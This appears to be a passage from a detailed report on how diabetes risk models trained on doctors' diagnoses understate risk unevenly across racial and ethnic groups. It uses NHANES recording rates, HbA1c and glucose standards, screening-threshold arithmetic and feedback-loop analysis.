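Blood test results differ between groups even among people without diabetes. In the 2011–2016 survey, Black adults without diabetes had the highest median HbA1c of the four groups, 5.6% compared with 5.3% for White adults. But they had the lowest median fasting glucose, 93.0 mg/dL compared with 94.5 for White adults. Asian adults had the highest median two-hour glucose, 107.2 mg/dL, compared with 101.7 for Black adults and 99.5 for White adults.

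Ziemer and colleagues (2010) found that HbA1c runs higher in Black than in White Americans at the same glucose level. Mostafa and colleagues (2012) found a similar difference between South Asian people and White Europeans. Because the diagnostic cut-off is a fixed number, a gap of a few tenths of a point can change a diagnosis. Two people with the same glucose could have HbA1c values of 6.3% and 6.6%, and only the second would have diabetes by this test.

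Some inherited conditions can instead make HbA1c lower than a person's glucose would suggest. Two of these, sickle cell trait (having one copy of the gene that causes sickle cell disease) and G6PD deficiency (a shortage of an enzyme that protects red blood cells), are more common in people of African ancestry. HbA1c may therefore overstate blood sugar in Black people on average while understating it in some of them. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's result would increase the error for those whose readings are already too low.

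Researchers disagree about whether the average difference should matter to doctors. William Herman and Elizabeth Selvin argued the two sides in *Diabetes Care* in 2016. Herman warned that if HbA1c is higher in Black patients for reasons unrelated to glucose, doctors who ignore this will diagnose and treat some of them wrongly. Selvin replied that a difference matters only if it changes what happens to patients, and that HbA1c predicts the complications of diabetes about as well in Black people as in White people. The American Diabetes Association also considers the link between HbA1c and complications similar in the two groups.

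The answer affects which recording rate to believe. If an HbA1c of 6.5% carries the same risk of eye, kidney and heart disease whatever a person's race, then the 83% recording rate for Black adults is sound, and doctors should have found the unrecorded cases. If complications follow glucose more closely, some of those unrecorded cases are artefacts of the test. Evidence that complications rise with HbA1c in both groups favours Selvin's position, but it does not quite settle which test should define the label, because risk could rise equally steeply in both groups and still be lower in one of them at 6.5%.

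### One abnormal result or two

Doctors normally want two abnormal results before diagnosing diabetes, but national estimates usually require only one. Blood sugar varies from day to day, and laboratory measurements vary too, so some people who are usually just below the cut-off will be above it on the day of the survey, and some who are usually just above it will be below. More people are wrongly counted than missed, because many more people are just below the cut-off than just above it.

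False positives can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose doctors have diagnosed 90% of diabetes cases in both Black and White adults, *D* is 15.4% for Black adults and 8.2% for White adults as before, and 1% of people without diabetes get a high result by chance. The apparent recording rate then falls to 86% for Black adults and 82% for White adults. False positives lower the rate more for White adults because a smaller share of them have diabetes. Using three tests gives each person without diabetes three chances of a false positive, which might explain part of the reversal, though nobody knows how much.

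*Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* (2022), by Michael Fang, Elizabeth Selvin and colleagues, applied stricter definitions to NHANES data on 30,492 adults from 1988 to March 2020. People had *confirmed* undiagnosed diabetes if their HbA1c and fasting glucose were both in the diabetes range. They had *persistent* undiagnosed diabetes if either result was high after statistical adjustment for normal variation within a person.

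The stricter definitions give much lower estimates of undiagnosed diabetes. Between 2017 and March 2020, 1.23% of adults had confirmed undiagnosed diabetes, which was 9.5% of all diabetes cases. Persistent undiagnosed diabetes affected 2.53% of adults, or 17.8% of cases. The *National Diabetes Statistics Report* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used single results from the same survey years and put undiagnosed diabetes at 3.4% of adults, or 22.8% of adult cases.

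The confirmed definition probably misses some real cases. Someone with high fasting glucose on two separate days meets the clinical criteria for diabetes, but would not count as a confirmed case if their HbA1c were 6.3%. The definition also excludes anyone whose only abnormal result is on the two-hour test. The two results it requires come from a single visit, so they can't show whether blood sugar stays high. And because everyone needs a high HbA1c to count, any group differences in that test also affect who is counted.

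Even so, the gaps between groups remain. Medical Xpress' *Study finds undiagnosed diabetes in US is significantly lower than current estimates* (2022) gives the prevalence of confirmed undiagnosed diabetes as 0.86% in White adults, 2.59% in Asian adults and 3.31% in Mexican American adults. Judging by the summary in medwireNews, these figures appear to be age-adjusted and to combine the surveys from 2011 to 2020. Fang and colleagues report that the undiagnosed share of diabetes cases was largest among Asian Americans and people with poor access to care, at between 23% and 61%.

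For Black adults, the comparison comes from an earlier study by Selvin's group, which applied the same two-test definition to surveys up to 2014. MedPage Today's *Most U.S. Adults with Diabetes are Properly Diagnosed* reports that confirmed undiagnosed diabetes was 2.24 times as common in Black adults as in White adults, 3.49 times as common in Asian adults, and 3.66 times as common in Mexican Americans. If the ratio for Black adults still held in the later data, about 1.9% of them would have had confirmed undiagnosed diabetes, but this estimate is rough because it combines studies from different periods.

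These ratios alone don't show that recording rates are lower, because diagnosed diabetes may be more common by the same factor. In the 2011–2016 survey, diagnosed diabetes was 1.9 times as common in Black adults as in White adults, which is close to 2.24 and well inside its confidence interval (1.40 to 3.07). So with confirmed tests, the recording rates for Black and White adults may be almost the same.

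The gap looks larger for Mexican Americans. Diagnosed diabetes was about twice as common among them as among White adults, while confirmed undiagnosed diabetes was 3.66 times as common (interval 2.37 to 4.95). For Asian adults, the corresponding ratios were 1.4 and 3.49. That difference is even larger, but the interval around 3.49 runs from 1.20 to 5.78, so this study alone does not establish it. The low recording rates for Asian adults on every test make the finding more credible.

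### What the latest surveys can and cannot show

The figures that use all three tests (HbA1c, fasting glucose and two-hour glucose) are about a decade old. The official estimates for 2017–2020 and 2021–2023 leave out the two-hour test, which makes the undiagnosed share of people with diabetes look smaller. That share was 25.2% in the 2011–2012 survey when only HbA1c or fasting glucose counted (American College of Physicians, 2015), compared with 31.4% in 2011–2016 when any of the three tests counted.

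Dividing diagnosed by total diabetes in CDC's 2017–2020 figures shows that about 81% of White adults with diabetes had a diagnosis, compared with 73% of Black adults, 72% of Hispanic adults and 68% of Asian adults. A high result on either test counted as diabetes. These rates are not adjusted for age, which could matter because younger people with diabetes are less likely to have a diagnosis. But age does not seem to explain the difference between Black and White adults, since CDC's age-adjusted estimates still show undiagnosed diabetes in 4.4% of all Black adults and 2.3% of all White adults.

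The overall recording rate for 2021–2023, calculated from the national figures, is about 72%. NCHS breaks the figures down by age, sex, weight and education but not by race or ethnicity. By the same calculation, the rate is 61% for people aged 20 to 39 and 75% for those aged 60 or over. It is 67% for people with obesity and 76% for people with a BMI under 25. This seems to conflict with the UK Biobank finding that heavier people get a diagnosis sooner, though that study followed people over time and used only HbA1c.

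Hu, Le and colleagues (2025) analysed the new survey by group in *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023*. They estimated that 23.3% of Black adults, 15.9% of Hispanic adults and 13.4% of White adults had diabetes, diagnosed or not. The interval for Black adults runs from 15.3% to 33.9%, so the estimate is of limited use for checking a model. The trends cover only these three groups, not Asian adults, who had the lowest recording rates in the earlier surveys.

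Hu and colleagues' combined data for 2017–2020 and 2021–2023 suggest a smaller gap between Black and White adults. White adults made up 55% of people with diagnosed diabetes and 53% of those with undiagnosed diabetes, while Black adults made up 14% and 16%. If the overall recording rate is about 72%, as in the latest survey, these shares imply recording rates only a few percentage points apart. Rounding alone could change that gap noticeably, so the combined data are a reason to treat the 81% and 73% above with caution, but not to replace them.

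The rise in the national total of undiagnosed cases is weak evidence that diagnosis is getting worse. CDC put the number of adults with undiagnosed diabetes at 8.7 million in 2021. Its January 2026 update, as reported in the American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes*, gives a figure of 11 million undiagnosed people among the 40.1 million with diabetes. But NCHS found that the age-adjusted share of adults with undiagnosed diabetes was 4.2% in both 2017–2020 and 2021–2023.

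Some people are missing from these comparisons. American Indian and Alaska Native adults have the highest rate of diagnosed diabetes in CDC's interview data, at 16.0%, but CDC's estimates from blood tests do not list them separately, so a developer cannot calculate their recording rate from the published tables. NHANES also leaves out people in institutions, and only 59% of those selected for the 2015–2016 survey took part in the examination. Survey weights correct for some of the differences between participants and nonparticipants, but they can't fully correct for the absence of people who avoid both surveys and doctors, whose diabetes is probably the most likely to be undiagnosed.

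### Which standard to use

For most audits of a US screening model, a high result on either HbA1c or fasting glucose is a sensible main standard, because recent national surveys and doctors commonly use both tests. The auditor should repeat the comparison with each test alone. This takes little extra work, and it matters most when comparing Black and White patients. If the model seems to understate risk for Black patients by HbA1c but not by fasting glucose, the auditor should report both results and leave the question open.

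A clinic that plans to screen with HbA1c alone has a reason to make HbA1c its main standard, since its programme will not diagnose patients whose HbA1c is normal. The results then show only how well the model predicts a positive HbA1c, which some people with diabetes don't have. Fasting glucose is still worth checking, particularly for patients with sickle cell trait or G6PD deficiency.

Estimating total undiagnosed diabetes also requires the two-hour test, because the other tests miss many of the people it identifies. This is especially true for Asian adults. Among those without a diagnosis, 8.6% had diabetes by at least one of the three tests, but only 3.7% had it by HbA1c. The drawbacks of including the two-hour test are an older and smaller sample and more false positives from single readings.

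Confirmed results are best for predicting how many new diagnoses a screening programme will produce. They are less suitable as the only standard for an audit, because they leave so few cases in each group and exclude some people a doctor would eventually diagnose. The persistent definition is a reasonable compromise for researchers who can adjust for day-to-day variation.

The screening threshold has to use the same definition of diabetes that the developer chose for the model. In 2017–2020, undiagnosed diabetes was almost three times as common when defined by one high result as when defined by two. A person who scores 1.5% for confirmed diabetes is therefore at higher risk than a person who scores 1.5% for a single high result. If a clinic switched from one high result to two but kept the same threshold, it would offer tests to fewer people.

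## Calculating the error in the score and in the screening decision

A developer who knows the recording rate can calculate in a few lines of arithmetic how far a model trained on diagnoses understates a person's risk. How much harm this error does depends on how a clinic uses the score. Testing everyone above a fixed risk creates a different problem from giving a limited number of tests to the highest scorers.

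### The score as a product

Let *x* stand for the facts a model has about a person, such as age and BMI. Let p(x) be the true risk, meaning the share of people with the same facts who have diabetes, and let c(x) be the recording rate among those who have it. Suppose for now that doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who does not have it. A person then has a recorded diagnosis only if they have the disease and a doctor has found and recorded it, so the probability of a diagnosis is

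g(x) = p(x) × c(x)

A model trained on diagnoses estimates the probability of a recorded diagnosis, g, not the true risk, p. For example, if the true risk is 10% and the recording rate is 80%, a well-fitted model gives a score of 8%.

Computer scientists call this problem learning from positive and unlabeled data, because the training set identifies some people who have the disease but doesn't show whether anyone else has it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) uses diabetes as an example, since medical records usually list the diseases a patient has but not the ones they don't have.

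A developer cannot tell low risk from poor recording using diagnoses alone. A score of 6% could mean a true risk (p) of 6% with every case recorded, or a true risk of 10% with only 60% of cases recorded (c). Both would produce the same pattern of diagnoses, so collecting more records would not help. To estimate p and c separately, the developer needs either blood tests from some people or an assumption about how recording works.

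### Ratio and gap

The score is too low by a factor of c, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1/c. With a recording rate of 80%, there are 1.25 actual cases for every case the model predicts. In percentage points, the error is

p − g = p(1 − c)

This gap is simply the share of people who have undiagnosed diabetes.

The ratio and the gap can rank two groups in opposite orders. In the 2011–2016 national survey, with all three blood tests together as the standard, a model that predicted diagnoses correctly on average would give mean scores that are 32% too low for White adults and 25% too low for Black adults. The gap would still be larger for Black adults, at 5.0 percentage points compared with 3.9 for White adults, because diabetes is much more common among Black adults.

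When only HbA1c is used, the two measures agree, with Black adults having both the lower recording rate (83% against 87%) and the larger gap (3.2 points against 1.2). Anyone who reads that a model "understates risk most" for some group should therefore check which measure and which blood test the claim uses.

The gap between the true risk and the score better indicates how many people with diabetes a set of scores leaves out. The ratio of the two matters more for an individual decision, because a doctor sees the score but not the true risk. The true risk is the score divided by the recording rate, g/c, so if people with the same score differ in true risk, the difference comes entirely from the recording rate.

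### A fixed threshold

Suppose a clinic offers a blood test to everyone whose score is above a threshold t. A person gets the offer only if p × c is greater than t, which means that their true risk has to be greater than

t / c

With t = 1.5%, the recording rates from the national survey give these thresholds in terms of true risk:

| Group | Recording rate, HbA1c alone | True risk needed for a test | Recording rate, any of three tests | True risk needed for a test |
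|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 87% | 1.72% | 68% | 2.2% |
| Black | 83% | 1.81% | 75% | 2.0% |
| Hispanic | 81% | 1.85% | 67% | 2.2% |
| Asian | 78% | 1.92% | 62% | 2.4% |

Every threshold is above 1.5%, so some people in every group are not offered a test when they should be. Asian adults face the highest threshold by either blood test. Whether Black or White adults face the higher threshold again depends on the blood test, and is uncertain with either one. The confidence intervals for the HbA1c rates put the threshold between 1.63% and 1.81% for White adults and between 1.72% and 1.90% for Black adults.

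People whose true risk lies between t and t/c miss being screened, and their number depends on how many people in each group have a risk near the threshold. Figures from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues allow a rough estimate. In their model, 93% of Asian adults have a risk above 1.5% and 85% have a risk above about 2.5%, so about 8% fall in between. If those people are spread evenly across that range, raising the threshold from 1.5% to 1.92% would exclude about 3% of Asian adults from screening.

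Among White adults, 76% score above the 1.5% threshold and 85% score above about 1%, so scores are closer together around the threshold. If they are equally close together just above it, raising the threshold to 1.72% would mean that about 4% of White adults are no longer tested. The threshold moves about half as far for White adults, but the change affects a similar share of people.

Few of these people have diabetes, since their risk is under 2%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated that a cut-off of 2.5% for Asian adults, higher than any threshold in the table, would miss only 0.7% of those with the disease. So when each group has a single recording rate and the screening threshold is as low as 1.5%, label bias leaves a noticeable number of people untested but leads to few missed cases.

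The harm rises with the threshold. A clinic that tests only people who score above 10% would test Asian adults only if their true risk was above 12.8% (by the HbA1c rate), and more than one in ten of the people it wrongly left untested would have diabetes.

If the recording rate were the same for everyone, the clinic could fix the problem by lowering the threshold. With c = 80%, a score of 1.2% corresponds to a true risk of 1.5%, so the clinic would test everyone who scores above 1.2%.

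### One rate per group is a simplification

Recording rates also vary within each racial group, but the table uses a single rate for each. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. The recording rates are therefore 71% and 84%, and a 1.5% threshold becomes 2.1% for uninsured people and 1.8% for insured people. That difference is larger than the one between White and Asian adults when diabetes is measured by HbA1c.

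Recording rates vary more widely when researchers estimate them from everything in a patient's record. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied UK Biobank participants whose HbA1c was in the diabetes range and predicted, from their earlier records, which of them already had a diagnosis or treatment on file. Among the tenth of participants with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had one, compared with 98% among the highest tenth. Some of this spread is a result of diagnosis, because people with a diagnosis get regular blood tests and prescriptions. Even so, a single average can hide people whose recording rate is far below it.

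People near the 1.5% threshold probably have lower recording rates than the table assumes. They are mostly young, and in the 2021–2023 national survey doctors had diagnosed only 61% of the people aged 20 to 39 who had diabetes. At that rate, the threshold becomes 2.5%.

### A fixed number of tests

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that resources do not constrain diabetes screening decisions, since it would be feasible to offer regular tests to every US adult if doctors thought it advisable. A clinic or outreach programme may still have staff and money for only a few hundred tests. It would then test the people with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores would matter.

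A constant recording rate doesn't change the order of patients, so the clinic tests the same people as it would with the true risks. Bekker and Davis show that the order also stays the same if the recording rate rises with risk, because p and c then increase together. This could happen with diabetes if doctors are more alert to it in older and heavier patients.

The order changes when people with similar risks have different recording rates. At the HbA1c rates, a White patient with a true risk of 10% scores 8.7%, while an Asian patient needs a true risk of 11.2% to get the same score. A clinic with one test left would therefore give it to the White patient rather than to an Asian patient with a true risk of 11%.

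A clinic that is looking for undiagnosed diabetes also needs a different probability from p. It tests only people with no diagnosis, so it needs to know how likely such a person is to have the disease. Among people with the same facts *x*, a share g have a diagnosis, a share p − g have diabetes without a diagnosis, and a share 1 − g have no diagnosis at all. The chance that a person with no diagnosis has diabetes is therefore (p − g) / (1 − g). Since p = g/c, this can also be written as

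u(x) = g(1 − c) / (c(1 − g))

Jeong and colleagues derive the same expression from Bayes' rule. The expression is easier to interpret as the product of two factors. The first, g/(1 − g), is the odds of having a diagnosis. The second, (1 − c)/c, is the number of undiagnosed cases for every diagnosed one.

Suppose two people both score 10% and neither has a diagnosis. Doctors have diagnosed 95% of diabetes cases in the first person's population and 60% in the second's. Among 1,000 people like the first, 100 have a diagnosis and about 5 have undiagnosed diabetes, so each of the 900 people without a diagnosis has a 0.6% chance of having diabetes. Among 1,000 people like the second, 100 have a diagnosis and about 67 have undiagnosed diabetes, so the chance is 7.4%. The second person is almost 13 times as likely to have undiagnosed diabetes as the first, despite having the same score.

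Their total risks differ much less, at 10.5% and 16.7%. Modest differences in recording rates therefore matter more in the search for undiagnosed cases than in an estimate of total diabetes. For a person who scores 10% and has no diagnosis, the survey's recording rates give the following chances of undiagnosed diabetes:

| Group | By HbA1c alone | By any of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 5.2% |
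| Black | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Hispanic | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Asian | 3.1% | 6.8% |

When diabetes is defined by HbA1c, an Asian adult is almost twice as likely as a White adult with the same score to have undiagnosed diabetes, even though the recording rates are only nine percentage points apart. When the recording rate c is high, small errors in it change these figures a lot. The confidence interval for c in White adults runs from 83% to 92%, and their chance of having undiagnosed diabetes by HbA1c would be 2.3% at the low end and 1.0% at the high end.

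Ranking people by their true total risk would not fully solve the problem either. One person could have a total risk of 20% and a recording rate of 95%, and another a total risk of 10% and a recording rate of 60%. If neither has a diagnosis, the first has a 1.2% chance of undiagnosed diabetes and the second has a 4.3% chance. A perfect model of total diabetes would rank the first person higher, but a clinic with one test should give it to the second. This conflict disappears when the recording rate is the same for everyone, because u, p and g then rank people in the same order.

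Chohlas-Wood and colleagues apply the 1.5% threshold to the risk of total diabetes, diagnosed or not, so the same threshold should not be applied to u. At a recording rate of 78%, a person with no diagnosis and a total risk of exactly 1.5% has only a 0.3% chance of undiagnosed diabetes. A clinic that switched to u and kept the 1.5% threshold would test far fewer people. It would need a new threshold, based on how likely undiagnosed diabetes must be to justify a blood test.

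### Adding race to the inputs

Adding race and ethnicity to a model's inputs does not correct for cases missing from its training labels. The model estimates each group's risk multiplied by the share of that group's cases that were recorded, so missed cases lower a group's scores just as less disease would. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues included race and ethnicity in their diagnosis-trained model, and its scores were still too low for every group.

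Leaving race out would not necessarily be better. The national survey's estimates for adults of the same age, sex and BMI allow a rough comparison. In these estimates, a high result on any of the three tests counts as diabetes. The score without race is the average diagnosis rate across all groups.

| Group | Average score without race | Average score with race | Diabetes, diagnosed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
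| White | about 10% | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| Black | about 10% | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Hispanic | about 10% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Asian | about 10% | 17.1% | 27.0% |

Adding race to the model brings the scores for Black, Hispanic and Asian adults closer to the correct values, though they remain 27% to 37% too low. These groups have so much more diabetes at a given age and weight that their diagnosis rates are also higher, despite the missed cases. The score for White adults becomes less accurate, falling from about 10% to 8.0% when the correct figure is 11.9%, because the model no longer averages them with groups that have more diagnoses.

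Race lowers a group's score only if the difference in recording rates outweighs the difference in risk. If doctors have diagnosed 84% of cases in one group and 71% in another, the two groups get the same score when the second has 1.18 times the risk of the first (0.84 / 0.71). Below that ratio, the second group scores lower even if it has more diabetes.

This reversal could plausibly happen when health insurance is an input. Suppose that 10% of uninsured people and 9% of insured people of the same age and weight have diabetes. If doctors have recorded 71% of the cases among uninsured people and 84% among insured people, the model would score the two groups 7.1% and 7.6% and rank the insured people first. Using the national survey data, Mikhaeil and colleagues added insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses. Its predictions of actual diabetes got worse, and it understated uninsured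 people's risk more than insured people's.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend dropping an input in this situation, because it is associated with a higher chance of the label but a lower chance of the disease, or the reverse. Their advice probably does not apply to race in a US diabetes model, since Black, Hispanic and Asian adults are more likely both to be diagnosed with diabetes and to have it than White adults of the same age and weight.

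Removing race would not keep differences in recording out of the scores, because insurance, the number of clinic visits and past spending also affect a person's chances of a diagnosis and differ between groups. To illustrate the effect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical costs, using data that Obermeyer and colleagues released on care for high-need patients. One model used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

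Spending is a worse proxy than a diagnosis, but developers who can train only on diagnoses still have good reason to question any input that mostly reflects how often a person sees a doctor.

### False diagnoses

So far the formulas have assumed that everyone with a diagnosis has diabetes. If doctors also record a diagnosis for a share f of the people who do not have it, the score becomes

g = pc + (1 − p)f

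The extra term raises the score, and it matters most for people at low risk because nearly all of them are healthy. With a recording rate of 80%, false diagnoses in 0.3% of healthy people would bring the score for a person with a true risk of 1.5% back up to 1.5%. At a true risk of 20%, false diagnoses in 5% of healthy people would be needed to cancel the error. A few mistaken codes could therefore offset much of the shortfall near the screening threshold while leaving the scores of high-risk people far too low.

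False diagnoses can arise in several ways. A clerk may enter a diabetes code for a visit meant to rule the disease out. A survey respondent whose doctor mentioned prediabetes may report diabetes. A developer who counts every metformin prescription as diabetes will include some people who take the drug for other reasons.

The rate of false diagnoses is hard to estimate, because someone who was correctly diagnosed may have a normal blood test after treatment or weight loss. Researchers therefore usually count everyone with a diagnosis as having diabetes. Jeong and colleagues do this in their derivation, which counts a person as positive if they have either a record of diabetes or a high HbA1c. Then g = pc holds by definition, but p becomes the probability of ever having had a record of diabetes or having a high HbA1c now. Mikhaeil and colleagues also assume no false diagnoses, and describe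 how to relax the assumption by letting some healthy people receive a diagnosis at random.

The recording rates also depend on the convention of counting every diagnosis as correct. By fasting glucose, doctors appear to have diagnosed 90% of diabetes in Black adults, but that figure includes any diagnoses made from HbA1c in patients whose glucose was never high. If glucose is the right standard, some of those diagnoses are false and the true recording rate is lower than 90%. A survey that tests people only after their diagnosis can't show how much lower.

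### How missed cases could shape the next model

When a clinic acts on a model's scores, it also changes the data that later models learn from. Chang and colleagues warn that this creates a feedback loop in which undertesting carries over from one round of training data to the next.

Retraining the model on diagnoses that it has influenced could increase the error. Suppose a White patient and an Asian patient both have a true risk of 1.8%. With recording rates of 87% and 78%, they score 1.57% and 1.40%, so a clinic with a 1.5% threshold tests patients like the White patient but not patients like the Asian patient. Testing might raise the recording rate for the first group to 95%. If doctors come to rely on the model and otherwise test only people with symptoms, the rate for the second group might fall to 50%. A model retrained on the new diagnoses would give the two patients scores of 1.71%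 and 0.90%, so one score would be almost twice the other even though their true risks are still the same.

In this example, retraining also makes the first patient's score more accurate, because screening finds missed cases among the people it tests and brings their recording rate closer to 100%. With a threshold as low as 1.5%, most adults would be tested, and the harm would fall on the smaller group who score just below it. A clinic with few tests would leave many more people untested.

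The loop increases the error only if doctors also cut back on other testing. If they use the model only to add tests, the second patient's recording rate stays at 78% and the score at 1.40%, so the error persists from one model to the next without growing.

Researchers have studied such loops mostly in theory. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, including one in which a model's training data depends on decisions people made using its earlier predictions. Diabetes screening would fit this kind, because a test affects whether the next training set contains a person's diagnosis but not whether the person has the disease.

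*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a system that recommends content to two groups of users and shows that feedback can bias labels even when the first model is accurate. Each recommendation raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, and each decision not to recommend lowered it by 20%. The retrained model drifted away from what users wanted until, after about 10,000 steps, its errors levelled off at around 0.2 in opposite directions for the two groups. The size of the effect depends on the numbers the researchers chose, so it does not indicate how large the effect would be in a clinic.

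No study appears to have observed the loop in a working diabetes programme. Chang and colleagues present it as a risk, and their evidence consists of proofs, simulations and differences in testing rates in hospital data. To detect it, researchers would have to use blood tests to measure recording rates before a clinic adopted a model and again after a developer retrained it, then compare people just above and just below the threshold.

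Developers can guard against feedback by not using the model for some patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that developers need recent data from ordinary care without the model, because otherwise a retrained model estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old scores. When doctors act on a high heart risk score, they may prevent the event, so high-risk patients look safer in the next round of data. Diabetes screening has the opposite effect, because acting on a high score produces more diagnoses.

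For diabetes, such a hold-out group would stop the model from influencing its own labels, but the labels would still be incomplete because doctors in ordinary care also miss cases. Blood tests for a random sample of people below the threshold would address both problems, but would require testing many people who are very unlikely to have the disease.

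## Comparing the two labels in a national survey

Because NHANES includes both labels for the same adults, a researcher can train one model on doctors' diagnoses and another on measured diabetes, then see how much their scores differ. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues made this comparison in one plot and a few paragraphs of a longer argument about fairness rules for algorithms.

### The two models

The data came from four rounds of the survey, from 2011 to 2018. The sample was about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a BMI between 18.5 and 50. It followed the sample in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States* (Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2022). Both models used age, BMI, and race or ethnicity as inputs. For the first model, a person had diabetes if a doctor had ever diagnosed it or the survey's blood test showed it. For the second, only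 the doctor's diagnosis counted.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then plotted each model's scores, up to 5%, against the share of people in each group who had diabetes by the fuller definition. The first model's scores matched the observed rates well. The second model's scores were too low for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Since the models differed only in their labels, the second model's label is the likely cause of its low scores.

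A model that fits the diagnoses well will underestimate diabetes risk on average in any group with undiagnosed cases, so part of this result was inevitable. The survey was needed to determine whether the size of the underestimate differs between groups.

The published evidence on that point is thin. The paper gives no numerical values for the plotted curves and doesn't name the blood test or the cut-off. It describes a test given to the entire survey population, which is consistent with HbA1c, because NHANES gave the glucose tests only to a subset. If the test was HbA1c, the extra shortfall for Black patients may disappear when fasting glucose is used instead. When cases are defined by fasting glucose, doctors appear to have diagnosed a larger share of them in Black adults than in White adults. The data and code are public, so another researcher could rerun the comparison with a different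 test.

There are also few cases near the screening threshold. The American College of Physicians' summary of the study by Aggarwal and colleagues lists 2,658 Asian adults in a sample of 19,335 from the same surveys. If about 8% of them have a risk between 1.5% and 2.5%, as the distribution in the later paper suggests, that is around 210 people, of whom perhaps four have diabetes. The apparent recording rate would be 50% if doctors had diagnosed two of those four and 100% if they had diagnosed all of them. Any curve through that range therefore depends heavily on data from people at higher risk.

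Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to health care explains part of the pattern. That is plausible, but the comparison can't test it because neither model included a measure of access. The explanation looks incomplete for Asian adults, who visit a clinic nearly as often as White adults but are much less likely to get a diabetes test.

### Leaving out race and using the wrong label

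The same paper also compares models with and without race and ethnicity, which is easy to confuse with the comparison of labels. Leaving out race makes scores too low for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, and so does training on diagnoses. But the two problems affect White patients differently and need different fixes.

| | Diagnosis or blood test as label | Diagnosis alone as label |
|---|---|---|
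| Race and ethnicity left out | Too low for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, too high for White patients | Not reported; probably lower still for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, with the two errors partly cancelling for White patients |
| Race and ethnicity included | About right in every group | Too low in every group, most of all for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients |

Adding race to the inputs fully corrects only the errors in the left-hand column.

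For Asian patients, leaving out race seems to be a bigger problem than training on diagnoses. In a model trained on the fuller label without race, a score of 1% corresponded to an actual diabetes rate of about 1.6% in Asian patients and 0.5% in White patients. For a model that includes race but is trained on diagnoses, the recording rates by HbA1c imply that a score of 1% would correspond to an actual rate of about 1.3% in Asian patients and 1.15% in White patients.

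Combining the two errors gives a rough estimate for the unreported case, a model trained on diagnoses without race. If doctors had diagnosed 85% of cases overall, a score of 1% from this model would correspond to a true risk of about 1.9% for an Asian patient and 0.6% for a White patient, so the White patient's score would still be too high. With a standard that finds more undiagnosed diabetes, such as all three blood tests together, the White patient's score could be too low instead.

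The paper's most quotable figures are in the left-hand column. Without race, the model would pass over nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from a test, and would recommend tests for about 9% of White patients who could expect a net loss. Neither figure measures label bias, because the label in that comparison included the blood test. The rough estimate for the label alone, based on HbA1c recording rates, was that about 3% of Asian adults and 4% of White adults would no longer be offered a test. Citing the 14% as the harm from diagnosis labels would therefore probably overstate that harm more than fourfold.

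Adding more inputs does not necessarily make up for leaving out race. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used the same surveys to test a model that added family history, waist circumference, income, insurance and several other variables. Its scores were still miscalibrated by race and ethnicity.

### Where the 1.5% threshold comes from

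How much these errors matter depends on the threshold, and the 1.5% threshold has a less solid basis than its use suggests. Aggarwal and colleagues started from the US Preventive Services Task Force's rule, which covers adults from age 35 with a BMI of at least 25. They estimated how common diabetes was among 35-year-olds with a BMI of exactly 25. The estimates were 1.4% for White adults, 3.0% for Hispanic adults, 3.5% for Black adults and 3.8% for Asian adults.

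They then found the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each group reached the same 1.4%. It was 20 for Asian adults, 18.5 for Hispanic adults and below 18.5 for Black adults. On this reasoning, a clinic that wanted to use the same risk threshold for every group would test almost all Black and Hispanic adults over 35. In the Scientific American article *Diabetes Screening Standards in the U.S. Miss the Disease in Many People*, Quyen Ngo-Metzger, a former scientific director of the Task Force, said the rule should change because most diabetes studies had been done in middle-aged White people.

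The 1.5% threshold appears to be this 1.4%, rounded up. If so, it is the risk of the lowest-risk White adults the guideline covers, and nobody derived it by weighing a test's costs and benefits. It marks the point where benefits begin to exceed costs only if the Task Force set its limit correctly for White adults.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0% to 2.0%. Judging by the HbA1c recording rates, training on diagnoses raises the true risk at which a person qualifies for a test from 1.5% to between 1.7% and 1.9%, depending on the group. That shift is smaller than the uncertainty in the threshold. However, an error in the threshold applies to everyone, while training on diagnoses means that some groups need a higher true risk than others to qualify.

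### How many people would go untested

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues write that the miscalibrated scores "could lead to under-screening", most severely for racial and ethnic minorities, but they do not count the people affected. Their other figures suggest that the number would be small, because most adults are well above the threshold. With accurate scores, 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White patients qualify for a test.

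On the rough estimates above, about 300 of every 10,000 Asian adults and 400 of every 10,000 White adults would lose the offer of a test under a diagnosis-trained model. About five of the 300 and six of the 400 would have diabetes. Measured by the number of people affected, the prediction that minorities would suffer most therefore does not hold for Asian adults. They face the higher threshold, but fewer of them have a risk close to 1.5%.

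Even a perfectly calibrated model misses some cases at this threshold, and more of them are in White patients. Among people with diabetes, 1.7% of White patients had a predicted risk below 1.5%, compared with less than 0.1% of Asian patients.

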